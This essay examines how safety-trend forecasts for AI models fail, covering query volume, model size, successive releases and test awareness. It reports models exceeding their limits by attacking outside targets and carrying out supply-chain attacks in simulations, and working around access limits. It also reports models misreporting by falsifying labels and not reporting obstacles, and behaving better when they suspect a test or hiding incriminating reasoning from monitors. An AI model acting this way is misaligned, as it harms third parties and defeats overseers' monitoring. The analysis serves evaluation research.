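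Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

Risk can also build up across many queries even if no single query is dangerous, as it does when someone repeats one request. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

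### Why this trend can't reverse, and what can

The largest risk found can't fall as a tester adds queries. If M_n is the highest elicitation probability among the first n queries, then

M_(n+1) = max(M_n, p_(n+1)) ≥ M_n.

The highest risk measured so far can't fall as queries are added, because each new query either exceeds it or leaves it unchanged. The chance of at least one harmful reply can't fall either, because each query is another opportunity for one. The forecast can still be wrong about how fast these figures rise, but not about their direction.

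This holds for one model at fixed settings. Quantizing the model or giving it a longer context changes the elicitation probability of every query, and therefore the constants C and k. In the hypothetical table, model A is safer than model B at 1,000 queries and less safe at 100,000, although neither model's risk ever falls. A tester who relies on a small test could therefore pick the wrong build for a large deployment. To avoid this, the tester has to fit a separate curve for each build.

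At a temperature of 0, elicitation probabilities estimated by repeated sampling are about 0 or 1, so they give no early sign of a failure that a forecast could extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. Attackers change their queries when old ones fail, and users find new uses for a model, so real risk could grow faster than the curve predicts. The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, mentions forecasts for millions of queries, but the experiments checked no forecasts beyond 500,000.

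### A straight line through the smaller models

There is no such guarantee for model size. The PaLM results from Wei and colleagues, some of which were U-shaped, can be used to test how well a line through small models predicts a large one. The table shows results for the ten contest tasks that they scored by accuracy, in per cent. The forecast extends a straight line through the first three models, with size on a logarithmic scale.

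| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | Forecast, 540 billion | Measured, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 9 | 76.0 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 35 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 21 | 59.9 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 59 | 90.6 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 16 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 64 | 82.7 |
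| Negation QA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 25 | 40.0 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 31 | 36.7 |
| Pattern Matching Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Below 0 | 0.1 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 49 | 44.1 |

The line was too pessimistic by 6 to 67 points on eight tasks, about right on one and too optimistic on Redefine. Some of the failures were predictable, since results such as 100, 0 and 57.7 clearly don't follow a straight line. The failure on Sig Figs, which asks models to round numbers to a given number of significant figures, is more worrying because the line explained 90% of the variation among the three smaller models but missed the largest by 39 points. Leaving out the smallest model, which had far less training data, made the forecast worse, at 15%.

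A proper margin of error would have given some warning, but forecasters who show only the trend line leave it out. With three points and two fitted constants, the 95% prediction interval for Sig Figs is 21% plus or minus 78 points, which covers nearly every possible result.

The contest selected these tasks because larger models did worse on them, so recoveries are probably more common here than elsewhere. Forecasts can also be too low, as in Canale's model, where trend lines fitted to small AI models underestimate the burden of keeping large ones safe.

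### Curves that allow breaks

A forecaster who expects a turn can fit a curve that is able to bend. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed one in 2022, the broken neural scaling law. With a single break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where x is model size and y is the metric. The break is at size d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent −c₀. Well above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The trend reverses if those two exponents have opposite signs. Each extra break adds another factor with three more constants.

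Such a curve can describe a U shape very well once the data include both sides of it. But a curve with one break has six constants, too many for the four PaLM sizes to determine. No amount of data on small models can locate a sharp break far beyond the largest model measured. The table gives invented failure rates, in per cent, for a = 0, b = 40, c₀ = 0.3, c₁ = −0.5 and f = 0.2.

| Model size | No break | Break at 1,000 | Break at 10,000 |
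|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 4.0 |

At size 100, the curve that breaks at 1,000 differs from the unbroken curve by one part in a million, because (100/1,000)^5 is 0.00001 and the formula shrinks that further. A developer who has tested models only up to size 100 would find that all three curves fit equally well.

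A gradual break is easier to predict. With f = 1, the failure rate at size 100 would be 10.5% instead of 10.0%. But detecting a gap of half a percentage point takes tens of thousands of prompts, and a forecaster would still have to rule out other causes, such as a small difference in training data.

### What successive releases show

Companies replace their models every few months, which gives forecasters another series to extend. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second-to-last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which simulated hacking tests to see whether models would attack outside targets. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use.

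| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Worked around a warning or access limit | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels (Apollo Research) | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| Supply-chain attacks in simulations (UK AISI) | Lower rate | Higher rate |
| Reasoning mentioned being tested, in the coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |

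OpenAI therefore had good reason to call the new model better aligned on its own tests. But UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out supply-chain attacks more often than both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5. Even within the coding tasks, flags for credential searches became more frequent while most other kinds became less frequent. The direction of the trend depends on the test, as it did with model size.

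The fall from 73 flags to 34 is nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that the monitor may have caught a smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and it found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's serious actions, it would have to have caught only 37% of GPT-6 Astra's for the true numbers to be equal. A drop that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions are usually recognizable without the reasoning, but a smaller drop could account for part of the improvement.

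OpenAI released its next flagship in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but more often failed to report obstacles that had blocked their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. This may be right, but the scores alone are not enough to establish it.

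### Why a release is a poor data point

A new release differs from the last one in many ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to GPT-6 Astra's pre-training data, to the grading during reinforcement learning and to its training against jailbreaks, and the model is more capable. Four releases allow only three comparisons between consecutive releases, and there are far more than three possible causes. A forecaster can't tell which change produced the improvement, or whether the next release will include it.

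Developers also change their models in response to what they measure. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted what the GPT-6.2 models refuse after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. The published score therefore reflects both the original model and the adjustment. If developers fix only the failures their tests reveal, published metrics will improve faster than unmeasured behaviour.

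The choice of prompts can create a trend by itself. OpenAI built some of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. If two equally safe models each fail on 10% of prompts, but not always the same ones, then on a test made only of prompts the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected older models to score low on its fixed set of jailbreaks for this reason. It took half of those prompts from an attacker model that hadn't supplied training data. This helps to show that the new model didn't just learn an attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the selection against the older models.

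Trend lines built from scores in old system cards are even less reliable. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and data change over time. A usable trend line requires running the old and new models on the same prompts, with the same judge and settings.

Surveys of many companies' models don't depend on one developer, but they reintroduce the differences between model families. Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, runs the Phare benchmark. Its *In-depth Analysis* covers more than 50 models on Phare and describes recent ones as "generally safer", with exceptions such as misinformation. Yet the trend line it displays for release date has an R² of 0.00, meaning that it explains none of the variation in safety. That value seems to apply only to the tests of bias, so it neither supports nor refutes the broader claim. An R² of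 zero is also possible when safety rises and then falls, as with scores of 50, 70, 80, 70 and 50 over five evenly spaced releases.

### When models suspect a test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI later replayed the situation in simulations. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested.

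This could be a real improvement, or the newer models may behave better only when they suspect a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. A simple formula shows what is at stake. If a model suspects a test in a share a of runs, attacks at rate t in those runs and at rate r in the others, the measured attack rate is

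m = (1 − a)r + a·t.

Suppose a model behaves unsafely 20% of the time when it believes the situation is real and 2% of the time when it believes it is being tested. If the share of test cases it recognizes as tests rises from 10% to 60% between two releases, the measured rate of unsafe behavior falls by about half, from 18.2% to 9.2%, although the model is just as dangerous when it believes the situation is real.

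Suspicion can also raise the measured rate. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked targets after reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated. With r at 5% and t at 30%, the same rise in a would increase the measured rate from 7.5% to 20%. Testers therefore can't know the direction of the bias unless they can estimate r and t separately.

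Järviniemi and colleagues rightly recommend treating a model's attacks as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation. Mythos 5 also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. In four earlier incidents that Anthropic examined, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet.

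One partial remedy is to leave out runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI did this with its coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so stated suspicion doesn't explain that improvement. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in only three days of testing were not substantial evidence either way.

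### Why capability trends are a poor guide

Capability has often risen faster than forecasters expected. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score a model would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%.

Capability trends persist because developers all push capability in the same direction and rarely release a flagship that is less able than the last. Safety trends may not be as persistent, since harm depends on both ability and willingness, and willingness can change at a different pace. In this invented series, ability doubles with every release.

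| Release | Ability | Willingness | Harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 20% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |

Harm falls by exactly a fifth in each of the first two steps, and extending that trend gives a forecast of 1.0% at the fifth release. The true figure is four times as high. Ability kept doubling as before, but safety training stopped cutting willingness by more than half each time, which is necessary for harm to fall when ability doubles.

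Greater capability can also weaken a safeguard directly. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for monitors to check. Giskard reports that larger models are generally safer except against encoded jailbreaks, because they are better at decoding the request. But a more capable model may also recognize a disguised harmful aim that a weaker one would miss. A forecast that capability will keep rising is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but not for predicting whether safety will improve or worsen.

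### How late a crossing comes to light

Company policies and compute thresholds depend on someone noticing when a model crosses a line. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulates how late that might be when evaluators can't afford all the tests they need. The model works in four steps:

- It projects ability every three months from 2025 to 2030. Ability is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time, and it doubles about every seven months.
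- It assumes that a task twice as long costs twice as much to test. A full evaluation includes tasks on which the system's chance of success ranges from 90% down to 10%.
- When money runs short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first.
- It then simulates many evaluations and records when each method of scoring first shows that ability has passed a threshold of about 12 days of human work. (The paper prints this as "220 seconds", but 2^20 seconds must be meant.)

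One scoring method adds up success rates, giving harder tasks more weight, roughly as many benchmarks do. It worked only with nearly the full budget. With less money, its warnings came late and often not at all. The other method fits a curve of success rate against task length to find the length at which the rate is 50%. Its warnings were not delayed in this way, even after large budget cuts.

A hypothetical example shows why. Tasks come in five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and each level takes twice as long as the one below. A system exactly at the alarm threshold succeeds on 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10% of the tasks at the respective levels, which gives it 5.4 points out of 15. The two hardest levels take up 77% of the testing time. Without them, the same system scores 3.9, and the alarm doesn't go off until the system scores 5.4 out of the remaining 6 points. That takes about one and a half further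 doublings of ability, or 11 months. If evaluators drop the three hardest levels, the maximum score is 3, so the alarm can never go off.

The simulation favours the fitted curve because Bova generated the results from a curve of the same form. Real systems sometimes fail short tasks and pass long ones, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. The reported median lag also leaves out runs in which detection never happened, which makes the weighted score look better than it is.

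In Bova's simulation, ability only rises, so a late alarm is still correct. Safety metrics can reverse, and the reversal may take several releases to confirm. Suppose a refusal rate peaks and then drops by two points with each release. A tester with 630 prompts has a 90% chance of detecting a five-point fall if 15% of prompts change outcome between the two models compared. The decline would therefore probably go unconfirmed until the third release after the peak, when it reaches six points. Confirmation could well take longer, because two different models usually disagree on more prompts than two builds of the same model.

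### What a forecast should state

A useful forecast includes the range that the tests covered, in the units of whatever is changing. If readers know that the tests covered models with 1 to 62 billion parameters, they can see that a prediction for 540 billion is about a model almost nine times the size of the largest one tested. A forecast about query volume should include the number of queries in the test and their source, and one about releases should list the models that the tester ran side by side.

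A forecast should also list the settings that stayed fixed, including precision, context length, temperature, reasoning effort, the system prompt and the judge. If any of them changed along the series, the forecaster should say so, because that change may have caused the trend. For recent models, the forecast should also report the share of runs in which the model mentions a test.

Finally, a forecast should give a probability that the trend reverses before the point it predicts. No good base rate exists yet, and the PaLM tasks are too unrepresentative to provide one. Researchers could estimate one by repeating the hold-out test on many safety metrics, hiding the largest model each time and counting how often the trend reversed.

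Assigning even a rough probability to a break in the curve changes the forecast. Suppose a developer has tested the invented models up to size 100, and gives a 90% chance to the unbroken curve and 10% to a break at 1,000. The expected failure rate at size 100,000 is then 0.9 × 1.3% + 0.1 × 12.6%, or about 2.4%, nearly twice the rate the unbroken curve predicts. The developer could also test a model of size 10,000 before building the larger one. At that size the two curves predict 2.5% and 8.0%, and a few hundred prompts would distinguish them.
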